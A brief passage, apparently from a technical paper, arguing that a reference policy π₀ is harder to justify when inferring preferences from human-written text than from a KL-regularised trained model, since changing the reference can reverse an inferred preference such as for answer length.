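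The choice of reference is also harder to defend for human authors. A trained model started from π₀ and its training penalised departures from it, whereas people did not start from any language model. The reference is therefore the analyst's convention, and changing it can reverse the sign of an inferred preference, as the example of answer length shows.
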